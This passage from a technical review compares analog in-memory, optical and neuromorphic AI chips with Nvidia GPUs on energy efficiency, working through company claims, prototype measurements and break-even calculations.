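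The team made the answer precise by repeating a rough calculation. Suppose we solve 3x = 10 using 0.3 as a rough value for 1/3. The first guess is 10 × 0.3 = 3. But 3 × 3 is 9, so the error is 1, and adding 1 × 0.3 gives 3.3. The error is now 0.1, and the same correction gives 3.33. Each round adds about one correct digit, provided the chip computes the error precisely. The team managed this by splitting each number across several 3-bit resistive cells, and reached 24-bit precision on 16 × 16 grids. The thousandfold gain was a projection for larger problems, and it compares an analog circuit on its best task with a processor built for something else.

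The gain has been smaller in work closer to applications. Sun's team tested a follow-up chip on recommendation data the size of Netflix's, and it was 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors and over 200 times as energy-efficient, according to VTC News' *Chip analog Trung Quốc xử lý nhanh gấp 12 lần chip số*.

In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix presented the AX100, a chip that was developed from the 2025 research and solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* repeats the company's claim that its method cut the cost of updating the parameters of two AI models by 92% and 56%. Those savings would equal gains of 12 and 2.3 times on that step, but Anatrix has not said what share of training the step takes up. Running a finished language model involves almost no equation solving, so these chips would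 barely affect the cost of a token.

### What the companies promised and delivered

Mythic, founded to sell analog flash chips, has the longest commercial record. In May 2021 it raised $70 million, bringing its total to $165 million, and said the money would speed up mass production (Mythic, 2021). Eighteen months later, its vice-president of engineering wrote on LinkedIn that the company had run out of cash before earning revenue (quoted in Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). Investors revived it with $13 million in March 2023. Mythic then expected its M2000 series to approach production in 2024, but its website now dates its next chip, the Vanguard M2, to 2027.

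Mythic (2025) raised another $125 million in December 2025 on the claim that its chips are 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. The website for its *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* campaign advertises 120 TOPS/W and calls the technology "operational, proven, and available today". But Microchip Technology describes 120 TOPS/W as a goal for the next generation, and Mythic's first chip reached 5.2. At 120 TOPS/W, the chips would be about 30 times as efficient as the B300 at 8 bits and 9 times at 4 bits, so most of a hundredfold gain would have to come from avoiding memory traffic.

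Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that matrix multiplication is "95% of the problem" and that the rest needs a digital partner. If he meant 95% of the energy, eliminating it would make the system 20 times as energy-efficient. A 100-fold gain would also require cutting the digital part's energy use to a fifth of its current level. This is presumably why Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors (Mythic, 2026).

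Its largest announced customer, Honda, will license the technology and plans to test prototypes in cars in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cars and drones each serve one user, so they cannot batch requests from thousands of people, and saving power in them is worth more than the electricity itself costs.

Other active companies have also aimed at small devices. EnCharge AI, a Princeton University spin-off, uses the capacitor approach. In 2025 it announced the EN100, a laptop chip rated at 200 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts, or 24 TOPS/W by the company's specification. TetraMem, which uses resistive memory, planned to send customers samples of a 22-nanometer chip for wearables and voice processing in the second half of 2026, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026). Katti and colleagues think data centers are unlikely to install such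 chips beside Nvidia's GPUs soon, because the chips lack the scale, software and batching support that data centers need.

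## Can computing with light beat digital chips?

Optical processors aim to save energy on the arithmetic itself, whereas analog memory arrays save it by leaving the weights in place. Optical processors carry numbers as light, which crosses a chip without heating it the way current heats a wire, and they can perform a whole matrix multiplication as the light passes through. Several companies have run real neural networks on such machines since 2025. The best documented machine, from the American company Lightmatter, is about as energy-efficient as a GPU from 2020. The much larger gains in company announcements are projections.

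### How light multiplies and adds

A filter that lets through a fraction w of the light multiplies the light's power by w. A photodetector, which turns light into current, adds the beams that land on it, because its current is proportional to their total power. Suppose the weights are the earlier grid with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and two beams carry the list (4, 5) as 4 and 5 microwatts. No filter can pass more light than it receives, so the weights have to be divided by 3, giving (0.67, 0.33) and (0, 1). The first detector then receives 4 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.33 = 4.33 microwatts, and the second receives 5. Multiplying these results by 3 gives 13 and 15. Most designs handle negative weights with pairs of detectors, much as analog memory uses pairs of cells.

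Engineers arrange the filters in several ways. A photonic crossbar splits each input beam evenly among all the outputs and puts an adjustable absorber on every path. A microring weight bank gives each input its own color and uses tiny loops that each pick out one color. Tuning a loop sets how its color is divided between the positive and negative detectors. A mesh consists of Mach-Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and recombine the halves. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits, and many interferometers in a row can produce any set of weights.

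Free-space machines shine light through the air instead of through channels on a chip. The light passes from a panel of pixels that hold the inputs, through a second panel that holds the weights, to an array of detectors. This uses the third dimension, which chips barely do, but the pixels are slow to change.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) proposed a free-space design without filters. The input and the weight both arrive as pulses of light, with amplitudes a and b. A half-silvered mirror combines the two waves into their sum and their difference, and a detector measures each. Detectors respond to the square of the amplitude, so subtracting one current from the other gives a result proportional to (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, and therefore to the product of the input and the weight. The detectors add up the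 products by accumulating charge over successive pulses, and the machine can use new weights at every pulse.

All of these designs leave out the simple nonlinear function that follows each multiplication. Networks need it to learn intricate patterns, according to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*. Most machines compute it with ordinary electronics, so after every layer they convert the light to a current, the current to a digital number, and the number back to light.

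### Why a bigger matrix should cost less per multiplication

Light travels through silicon waveguides, the channels that carry it across a chip, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum. Zhu and colleagues point out that a good electrical line is about as fast, so speed is not the attraction. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, lists eleven features that could give optics an advantage, starting with bandwidth. Light offers about 500 terahertz, against roughly 5 gigahertz for computer electronics, and many colors can share one channel without disturbing each other. That ratio of 100,000 overstates the advantage of a single device, because a transistor already switches in about a trillionth of a second. McMahon puts the ratio for single devices at perhaps 1,000. He thinks an optical computer will have to combine several of the eleven features to beat electronics.

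The best argument for optical computing is that it could save energy. Light needs no extra power to pass through a filter, so a machine uses energy mainly at the edges of the matrix, where it converts numbers to light and back. As with analog memory, an N × N matrix spreads the energy used at 2N edge points over N² multiply-accumulates.

In the design by Hamerly and colleagues, the weights also have to become light, and there are N² of them. They propose spreading that cost over a batch of B requests, each of which uses the same weights. If turning one number into light or back costs an energy e, then:

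energy per multiply-accumulate ≈ e × (2/N + 1/B)

Hamerly and colleagues estimated a few picojoules per neuron with existing parts. Suppose e is 3 picojoules and N is 1,000. With a batch of 1,000, each multiply-accumulate uses 0.009 picojoules, about a hundred times less than the 1 picojoule they gave for the best digital chips of the time. With a batch of one, it uses 3 picojoules, more than those digital chips. Digital hardware has also improved since 2018. The digital SRAM array from the previous section uses about 0.03 picojoules, which reduces the hundredfold advantage to three- or fourfold.

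The physical limit lies much lower. In simulations of networks that read handwritten digits, the larger networks kept most of their accuracy with 50 to 100 zeptojoules per multiply-accumulate, the energy of one photon or less (a zeptojoule is a billionth of a trillionth of a joule).

Hamerly and colleagues compare this with a minimum of 3 attojoules for a 32-bit digital multiplication. The multiplication erases about a thousand bits, and the Landauer limit is the least heat that physics allows for erasing each one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the optical result is far less precise.

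Practical projections fall between these extremes. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication (2021)* projects about 100 attojoules per multiply-accumulate at N = 4,096, or about 20,000 TOPS/W, counting converters and memory. The projection assumes tightly integrated memory that uses 100 femtojoules to supply a 4-bit number. An A100 uses about 190 times as much energy to read 4 bits from its L2 cache. With the A100's read energy, reading the inputs would add 4.6 femtojoules to each multiply-accumulate, more than 40 times the projected total.

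### Where the light goes

Optical components absorb and scatter light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and every 3 dB halves the light's power. Jahannia and colleagues put the loss at 0.2 to 0.5 dB per interferometer. For a 16 × 16 mesh, they calculate a loss of about 6.5 dB inside the mesh and 12 dB from splitting each input 16 ways. The total of 18.5 dB uses up most or all of the 15 to 20 dB that a practical chip can tolerate without amplifiers, so they build their simulated machine from 4 × 4 units.

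Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues derive how much electricity the lasers need:

laser power = 3 × √N × S / (3.1 × α × r × Δw × c)

S is the signal power the detectors need, about 22 microwatts at a billion samples a second. α is the fraction of light that gets from one input to one output. r is the share of its range that the modulator uses, here 0.3, and Δw is the difference in brightness between the largest and smallest weights. c is the fraction of its electricity that the laser turns into light. The paper's estimate of c is 9% for lasers mounted on silicon.

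In a crossbar, the fraction of light that arrives, α, is 1/N², because the chip splits each beam N ways and then loses another factor of N when it merges the beams. With 64 rows, 1/4,096 of the light arrives. If phase-change cells hold the weights (Δw = 0.26), the formula gives about 100 watts of laser power for 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.08 TOPS/W. Each input would need 140 milliwatts of light, but an on-chip laser usually supplies about 100. A larger crossbar would be even less efficient, because laser power grows faster than the number of multiplications.

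The share of light that passes through a mesh falls exponentially as the mesh grows. In an N × N mesh, each beam crosses up to N + 1 interferometers, so at a loss of 0.23 dB per interferometer, a 100 × 100 mesh passes only 0.5% of the light, before sharing it among the outputs. At 0.3 dB it passes 0.09%, and the lasers need five times the power. Holding the weights can use even more power than the lasers. A common method warms each interferometer with a 25-milliwatt heater, so 4,096 heaters draw about 100 watts. Phase-change materials hold a weight without power, but they wear out and change slowly.

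Microrings lose less light, but each input needs its own color, and only so many colors fit in a ring's usual 1-terahertz range. Each ring must respond to a band about ten times as wide as the signal, or it distorts the pulses. At a billion samples a second, each input therefore takes up 10 gigahertz, which leaves room for 100 inputs. At ten billion samples a second, there is room for only ten. Light is attractive for its speed, but higher speeds require smaller matrices, which are less efficient.

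Optical parts are also large. According to McMahon, a photonic chip holds about a million components per square centimeter, compared with ten billion transistors on an electronic chip. He adds that electronic chips can switch only a few percent of their transistors at once without overheating, which narrows the gap. The gap is still wide in practice. Lightmatter's four optical cores each measure 14 by 25 millimeters, according to Physics World, so their 65,536 multipliers take up about 1,400 square millimeters. One core of IBM's Hermes chip fits the same number in 1.4 square millimeters.

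Lasers draw power even when the chip is idle. A digital circuit saves some energy while it waits for data, but Jahannia and colleagues note that an optical chip busy half the time uses about twice the energy per result. Idle time is a risk because it is hard to supply data as fast as optical cores can process it. In *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing*, Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues (2026) modeled a small optical memory array running at 20 gigahertz with modern high-bandwidth memory beside it. In the model, the array reached 2.5 TOPS/W. Its own speed limited performance on two physics simulations, but memory bandwidth was the limit on a calculation common in machine learning and data mining.

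### Two estimates that count the electronics

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues at IBM and the universities of Heidelberg and Münster estimated the highest efficiency each on-chip design could reach while matching the accuracy of a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights. They got 15 TOPS/W for microrings, 10 for meshes and 0.4 for crossbars. These estimates include lasers, amplifiers and converters but not external memory, and they assume ideal passive parts.

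Even so, the microring figure looks generous. At a billion samples a second, each row needs an input converter, an amplifier and an output converter. Together these draw about 38 milliwatts by their central values, 30 of them for the amplifier. A 100 × 100 array would therefore use 3.8 watts to perform 20 trillion operations a second, or 5.3 TOPS/W before counting laser power. Reaching 15 TOPS/W would take nearly 300 rows, three times as many as the usual ring has room for. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues themselves say that exceeding 10 TOPS/W would need more than 100 rows and weights that draw no power.

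Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University, are more hopeful. In their simulations, one kind of crossbar was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, even with memory included. The ceiling of 0.4 TOPS/W came from another group's model of a different machine with the same name. The Texas and Arizona crossbar has only 8 rows and 8 columns, so it loses far less light to splitting. It sends 12 colors through each path, so each detector adds 12 products at once. It also collects light over several clock ticks before converting the sum, which spreads each conversion over more multiplications. Instead of storing weights, it uses fast modulators to write both sets of numbers into the light, so it can also handle the changing numbers in attention.

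The two groups mostly agree about meshes and microrings. Zhu and colleagues found that conversion, data movement and control used up much of the advantage of both. They also consider meshes unsuitable for attention, because a processor has to calculate the settings of all the interferometers for each new grid of numbers, which can take about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 grid. Across the designs, converters and modulators used the most energy, and efficiency fell steeply as precision rose.

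The hopeful result needs independent confirmation, because Zhu helped design the winning crossbar and the simulator comes from the same team. The test was also tiny. It covered about 2 million multiply-accumulates on a machine that could do roughly 60 trillion operations a second, while a B300 does 4,500 trillion. Such a test is least informative about the energy needed to supply a machine 70 times as large with data from external memory.

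### What the prototypes have measured

Lightmatter described its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It combines six chips, 50 billion transistors and a million optical components in one package. Without retraining, it ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy approaching that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* gives its speed as 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put its efficiency at 0.81 trillion operations a second per watt.

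The chip's "16-bit" arithmetic differs from ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The chip divides numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value, so that small numbers use more of the converter's range. It also amplifies the analog sum before conversion, which preserves the smallest differences but occasionally clips the largest values. On ordinary 16-bit numbers, at rated speed and power and with external memory included, an A100 gets 0.78 TOPS/W and an H100 gets 1.4. Lightmatter's figure equals one operation per multiplier at a billion cycles a second. If each of those operations is a whole multiply-accumulate, which the GPU figures count as two, the chip's efficiency doubles to 1.6 TOPS/W. The processor therefore matches a 2020 GPU at worst and slightly beats a 2022 GPU at best.

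This machine is less optical than its name suggests, because lasers broadcast the inputs but electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes a similar hybrid chip from another company, Lightelligence. This design avoids slow optical weights and long chains of lossy components, and is probably why Lightmatter could build 128 × 128 cores when others stop at 4 × 4. Physics World reports that the Lightmatter team thinks 512 × 512 would fit on one chip.

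*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), published in the same issue of *Nature*, describes Lightelligence's machine, PACE. It is good at quickly solving optimization problems in which a computer repeatedly multiplies a guess by the same grid of numbers and adjusts it each time. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* lists a 64 × 64 grid and a delay of 150 trillionths of a second for the optical step. The clock ticks only once every 1,000 trillionths of a second, so the electronics limit its speed. Both teams said their systems could be scaled up but needed further refinement, according to Nature Asia.

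Microsoft researchers described a third machine in *Nature* later in 2025. Their analog optical computer passes light through a panel of pixels that hold the weights, then feeds the sums back through analog circuits until the answer settles. It converts to digital only at the end, which removes most of the conversion overhead, but it suits only models that reach their answer by repeating the same calculation. The prototype held very few weights, and Microsoft projects a roughly hundredfold gain over GPUs only for a much larger version.

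In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT showed its newest optical processor running a language model together with an AMD GPU, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. The chip computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies, and in the demonstration they replaced a layer of attention. Q.ANT promises leaner models and lower operating costs but gives no measurements of the demonstration's speed, energy use or accuracy. Digital chips already have a fast method for Fourier transforms, which for 1,024 numbers takes on the order of 10,000 steps instead of the million needed to multiply by a full matrix. Using light therefore saves much less here than it would for an arbitrary matrix. Q.ANT plans to sell complete systems in the second half of 2027.

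Zhou (2026) claims the highest speed, more than 1,000 TOPS, in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, using the kind of detection that Hamerly and colleagues proposed. That is about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, and speed alone doesn't indicate energy use.

| Machine or design | TOPS/W | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 0.8 | Reported for a working chip, 16-bit block format |
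| Optical memory array (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | 2.5 | Model |
| Crossbars (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues) | up to 0.4 | Simulated ceiling, 4-bit weights |
| Meshes (same study) | up to 10 | Simulated ceiling, 4-bit weights |
| Microrings (same study) | up to 15 | Simulated ceiling, 4-bit weights |
| Neurophos's planned chip | 235 to 470 | Company projection, 4-bit |
| Nvidia's B300 | 4 at 8 bits, 13 at 4 bits | Manufacturer's peak rating |

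### Could Neurophos deliver 470 petaOPS?

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, makes by far the largest claim. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that its first product, the Tulkas T100, should perform 470 petaOPS (470,000 trillion operations a second) on 1 to 2 kilowatts. That is 235 to 470 TOPS/W, or about 290 to 580 times Lightmatter's figure, though the comparison is unfair to Lightmatter because Neurophos uses 4-bit numbers. The claimed efficiency is 18 to 37 times that of the B300 at 4 bits.

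The idea behind the claim is sound. Ordinary optical modulators are about 2 millimeters long, and Neurophos says it has made them 10,000 times smaller with metamaterials, surfaces whose fine structure controls light. A million of them would fit in 25 square millimeters, forming a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that is large enough for the edge argument to hold and would run at 56 gigahertz.

One such matrix would do 1,000 × 1,000 × 56 billion multiply-accumulates a second, which is 112 petaOPS. The advertised speed is four times that, so the product would need about four matrices or would have to send several signals through each modulator. Jacobs reports that the company's first chip has room for only one matrix.

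If converters were as efficient at 56 gigahertz as Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume they are at 10, which is optimistic, they alone would limit the chip to about 500 TOPS/W with 6-bit outputs, 280 with 7 bits and 150 with 8, according to the formula from the previous section. The projection is therefore possible only with fairly coarse outputs, and it leaves little power for lasers and memory.

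Getting data in and out looks harder. The matrix would take in 56 trillion 4-bit numbers a second and put out as many, for a total of about 56 terabytes a second. At the 38 picojoules per byte that an A100 uses for its L2 cache, this traffic would draw 2.1 kilowatts for a single matrix, more than Neurophos allows for the whole chip. The company needs memory right beside the matrix that uses many times less energy per byte. Jacobs describes a dense layer of SRAM and digital circuits surrounding the matrix for this purpose.

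Loading weights also takes energy, as it does for the digital SRAM array. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM takes as much energy as 5,000 to 11,000 multiply-accumulates at the projected efficiency, so each weight must be multiplied by thousands of inputs before it is replaced, or loading it will use more energy than computing with it. Prefill of long prompts allows this much reuse, and Neurophos intends the T100 for that phase, with Nvidia machines generating the answers.

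Neurophos has tested very little of this in public. Its chief executive, Patrick Bowen, told The Register that the company received its first test chip in May 2025 and that the chip proved ordinary factories could make the modulators (ServerNews, *ИИ-расчёты — в OPU*). The company raised $110 million in January 2026 from investors including Bill Gates's fund and Microsoft's. In April, Neurophos (2026) announced that its staff had nearly tripled and that it had hired managers with experience in volume production, but it gave no measurements of a working chip.

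ITC.ua's *Стартап створив оптичний процесор, удесятеро потужніший за NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives 2028 as the earliest date for mass production of Neurophos's T100 optical processor. If the T100 then delivered ten times the performance of Nvidia's Rubin chips at the same total cost, it would be 6.8 years ahead of a trend of 30% annual growth in performance per dollar, or 4.8 years ahead of a 40% trend. Neurophos also claims up to 100 times the performance and efficiency of leading chips, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold comparison.

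### Light between the chips

Optics is already entering AI data centers, but to move data rather than to compute. An optical link has to distinguish only a few levels of light, while an analog multiplier needs dozens or hundreds, and digital circuits at the receiving end restore the signal exactly. Optical links therefore largely avoid the precise converters that make optical computing expensive.

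Google connects up to 9,216 of its TPU chips through optical switches that steer beams of light with tiny mirrors (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*). In September 2026, the foundry Tower Semiconductor and the chip designer NewPhotonics began shipping, in high volume, optical chips that carry 800 billion to 1.6 trillion bits a second (Semiconductor Today, *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs*).

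Some companies that set out to compute with light have followed this demand. Lightmatter introduced its own account of the *Nature* processor by calling the work a look ahead and saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. It also conceded that data transfer would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy. Its business is now Passage, a system of optical connections between chips. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists four racks of production hardware that the company showed at a supercomputing conference in 2025.

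Salience Labs, which grew out of research at Oxford and Münster on computing with light, made a similar change. Its co-founder Wolfram Pernice co-wrote the study that set the ceilings of 15, 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W. The company now sells a 32-port optical switch and plans versions with 64 and 128 ports. Morgan expects the switch to change connections in under 300 microseconds, while mirrors take milliseconds. PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer from light, has also made a switch for AI networks. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) reports that the laboratory prototype loses less light than its rivals but has only eight ports, against 136 on Google's.

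Lightelligence still sells both computing cards and optical links. It released a second computing card, PACE 2, in 2025, and its Photowave links let processors share distant memory.

These links will not make computing suddenly cheap by themselves. Networking accounts for about 15% of the yearly cost of an AI data center in the earlier breakdown, so even a free network would give buyers only 1.2 times as much computation per dollar. Faster links could also shorten the time that expensive chips spend waiting for each other, which would benefit owners of ordinary digital chips.

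## Can brain-like chips run AI more cheaply?

Neuromorphic, or brain-like, chips are designed to skip most of the arithmetic and do the rest right beside the memory, whereas analog and optical chips are designed to do the arithmetic more efficiently. When processing sound that arrives as a slow stream, one neuromorphic chip used between a third and a thirtieth of the energy of a small GPU. On language models, neuromorphic chips have beaten GPUs that handle one request at a time, but they use more energy than a GPU with enough work to stay busy.

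### How a spiking chip works

A spiking neuron receives pulses of equal size, called spikes, instead of numbers. When a spike arrives, the neuron adds that connection's weight to a running total, so the chip doesn't need to multiply. Once the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and subtracts the threshold from the total.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and two connections with weights 4 and 5. At the first time step, a spike arrives over the first connection, and the total becomes 4. At the second step, spikes arrive over both connections and bring the total to 13, so the neuron fires and keeps the remaining 3. If no spike arrives at the third step, the chip does no addition.

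In each time step a neuron either fires or doesn't, so many designs represent a number by how many times a neuron fires over several steps. In T steps it can fire between 0 and T times, which gives T + 1 levels. Five steps give six levels, fewer than the eight of a 3-bit number.

Neuromorphic chips are event-driven, meaning they compute only when a message arrives. They also keep each neuron's weights in a small memory next to the circuits that update the neuron. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 such cores, each with room for up to 8,192 neurons (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). Some other designs use analog crossbars for the weights.

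GPUs gain much less from scattered zeros because their parallel threads run in lockstep and fetch weights in large regular blocks (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*). A thread that could skip a zero mostly waits for the others.

### The case for copying the brain

The human brain runs on 17 to 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. According to Katti and colleagues, gray matter gets about 3 watts of the brain's power, spending more than half of that on communication and only about 0.05 watts on computation. If communication takes that much more energy than computation even in the brain, a chip that sends fewer messages could save a lot of it. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) puts the savings at up to a factor of 1,000.

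The best evidence for the idea comes from tasks in which data arrive a little at a time. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), a network removes noise from speech and receives a new slice of sound every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used 1.1 millijoules per slice. The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, used 36.5 millijoules per slice when it processed each one as it arrived. Processing ten slices at a time cut this to 3.7 millijoules per slice, but collecting them takes 80 milliseconds, a long delay for a live conversation. Some of Loihi 2's gain also comes from lower precision, because it used 8-bit weights while the Jetson used 32-bit numbers.

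### When silence saves energy

A spiking network saves energy on arithmetic if:

T × s × E_add < E_mult

Here s is the spike rate, the share of time steps in which a neuron fires. E_add is the energy needed to add one weight, and E_mult is the energy needed for one ordinary multiply-accumulate. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking models, uses values of 0.9 picojoules for E_add and 4.6 for E_mult. With five time steps, the break-even spike rate is 4.6 / (5 × 0.9), or 102%, so spikes would save energy even if every neuron fired at every step.

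That result is too favorable to brain-like chips because 4.6 picojoules is the energy used by 32-bit arithmetic, while five time steps carry less information than a 3-bit number. A 3-bit multiplication uses far less energy. Ordinary networks also contain zeros, which *Sustainable AI* (2025) notes that conventional chips can skip. If a low-precision multiply-accumulate uses as much energy as three additions and 80% of the inputs are zero, the break-even rate falls to 3 × 0.2 / 5, or 12%.

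Sending spikes between cores also takes energy. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 3 picojoules to send one spike between neighboring cores on a chip like Intel's first Loihi. The figure is high because each spike travels as a separate packet with its own address. Sending ordinary numbers in a steady stream takes 0.25 picojoules per bit, or 0.75 for a 3-bit number. Counting only data movement, the five-step spiking network uses as much energy as the ordinary network when 5 × s × 3 = 0.75, which makes s 5%. Yan and colleagues get 5.7% when they include arithmetic and memory reads.

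| What the comparison counts | Break-even spike rate with five time steps |
|---|---|
| Additions against 32-bit multiplications | Over 100% |
| Additions against cheap multiplications, with zeros skipped | 12% |
| Arithmetic, memory reads and movement | 5.7% |

Networks that fire so rarely tend to be inaccurate. Yan and colleagues put the measured spike rates of an image classifier into their energy model. With three time steps, its neurons fired 5.5% of the time, and the spiking version used 1% less energy than the ordinary version, but both classified only 82% of the images correctly. With six steps, accuracy rose to 93%, but the spiking version used 1.8 times as much energy as the ordinary one. Sorbet, a spiking language model they cite, has a spike rate of about 20%. Similarly, the spiking transformer in *STEP* used slightly less energy on arithmetic than an ordinary low-precision one,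 but more in total once the calculation included memory.

Batching makes it even harder for spiking networks to break even, because a silent neuron saves fetching its weights from memory, and requests in a batch already share those fetches. In the model by Yan and colleagues, a four-step network with a 10% spike rate breaks even for a single request if messages make an average of 0.46 hops from one core to the next. With 64 requests, it breaks even only at 0.05 hops, so nearly all messages must stay within their own core.

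### What TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 have shown

IBM unveiled TrueNorth in 2014, in a program run by the US military research agency DARPA. The chip had a million neurons and 256 million connections, and it drew only 65 milliwatts, mainly because it did few operations per second. Katti and colleagues list its speed as 26 billion connection updates a second, or 2.5 picojoules per update. An A100 at its rated speed and power uses about half that energy per 16-bit operation, though the A100's manufacturing process is years newer.

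Intel followed with Loihi and, in 2021, Loihi 2. In April 2024 it announced Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips that can simulate up to a billion neurons and 128 billion connections. Each chip has 31 megabytes of memory, so the whole machine has about 36 gigabytes, less than half the external memory of one H100.

SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors, each with its own memory and a circuit for matrix arithmetic. Katti and colleagues list it at 6.4 TOPS/W, but *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers measured at most 2.77 TOPS/W, with 8-bit numbers and all data already on the chip. An H100 achieves almost the same efficiency without skipping zeros.

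When external memory is included, results for single network layers depend heavily on the kind of layer. On a small matrix-vector multiplication, SpiNNaker2 used 0.06 millijoules and an A100 GPU used 1.3, because the GPU drew over 100 watts while nearly idle. On a large matrix-matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 used 17 millijoules and the A100 used 4. SpiNNaker2 also took 24.5 milliseconds, over 700 times as long as the A100, and spent most of that time moving data to and from its external memory.

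Scholze and colleagues also cite a small language model that used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 joules on an A100, an 18-fold saving, although SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. In that comparison, the GPU processed one request at a time. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) reviews such results and notes that GPUs become more efficient with larger batches, while neuromorphic systems do not. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on four A100s, serving 64 requests at once cuts the energy per token about 34-fold. That model is much larger, but a similar gain for the small model would more than cancel the 18-fold saving.

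Published savings can also leave out the energy used to move data in and out. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single SpiNNaker2 chip had an advantage over ordinary processors during the simulation itself, but its system used 10 to 100 times as much energy as theirs to communicate with the hardware.

### Language models on Loihi 2

In the most thorough test on a language model, Abreu and colleagues ran a model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. They chose a design that suits the chip. Every weight is −1, 0 or +1, so the chip adds or subtracts instead of multiplying, and a fixed-size memory state replaces the KV cache. Neurons send each other 16-bit numbers, so even this model doesn't use the simple spikes described above.

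When generating text, Loihi 2 produced 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token. A Jetson running a transformer of similar size produced about 15 tokens per second at 719 millijoules or more per token. An H100 running the same model as Loihi 2 used about 10 joules per token, 24 times as much as Loihi 2, because a single request leaves such a large chip almost idle.

Reading a prompt gives a GPU more to do at once. Loihi 2 used 3.7 millijoules per prompt token, regardless of prompt length. On the same model, the H100 used 6.1 millijoules per token for 500-token prompts but only 0.9 for 16,000-token prompts, about a quarter as much as Loihi 2. The H100 improved because the longer prompts gave it enough work. At 3.7 millijoules per token, Loihi 2 gets about 0.2 TOPS/W, counting two operations per weight. Katti and colleagues list it at 15 TOPS/W.

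Several details of the test favor Loihi 2. Its figures leave out the first and last layers of the model, which would take about seven more chips, and the GPUs ran with 16-bit weights. The model is also weaker than its rivals, averaging 39.6% on six language tests against 51.1% for Qwen2, a transformer with 500 million weights. But the software was preliminary, and Abreu and colleagues hope to bring the 24-chip system close to the 59 millijoules per written token they had estimated from tests on one chip.

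Richter and colleagues propose setting more of the same model's numbers to zero. During training, the model learns a threshold for each group of connections, and any number smaller than the threshold becomes zero. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulates with little loss of quality. They project that the sparse model would use about 75 millijoules per written token on Loihi 2, which is 5.4 times less than the original model on the same chip and 16 times less than a transformer on a Jetson. These projections are based on measurements of the original model, and nobody has yet run the sparse version on the chips.

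### Why IBM gave up spikes

IBM's next chip after TrueNorth, called NorthPole, still has memory spread among its computing circuits, but it works with ordinary 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. Based on the break-even calculation, one possible reason is that the chip sends a 4-bit number once, while a neuron that counts spikes needs 15 time steps to express the same 16 levels.

In 2023 IBM reported in *Science* that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a 2017 GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometer process, with one twenty-second of the delay. Comparing chips made with similar processes isolates the effect of the design, but a buyer in 2023 could get newer GPUs. If GPU efficiency rose 29% to 40% a year, those were 4.6 to 7.5 times as efficient as the V100, and NorthPole was about three to five times as efficient as them. The result does show that most of the benefit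 of a brain-like layout is available without spikes.

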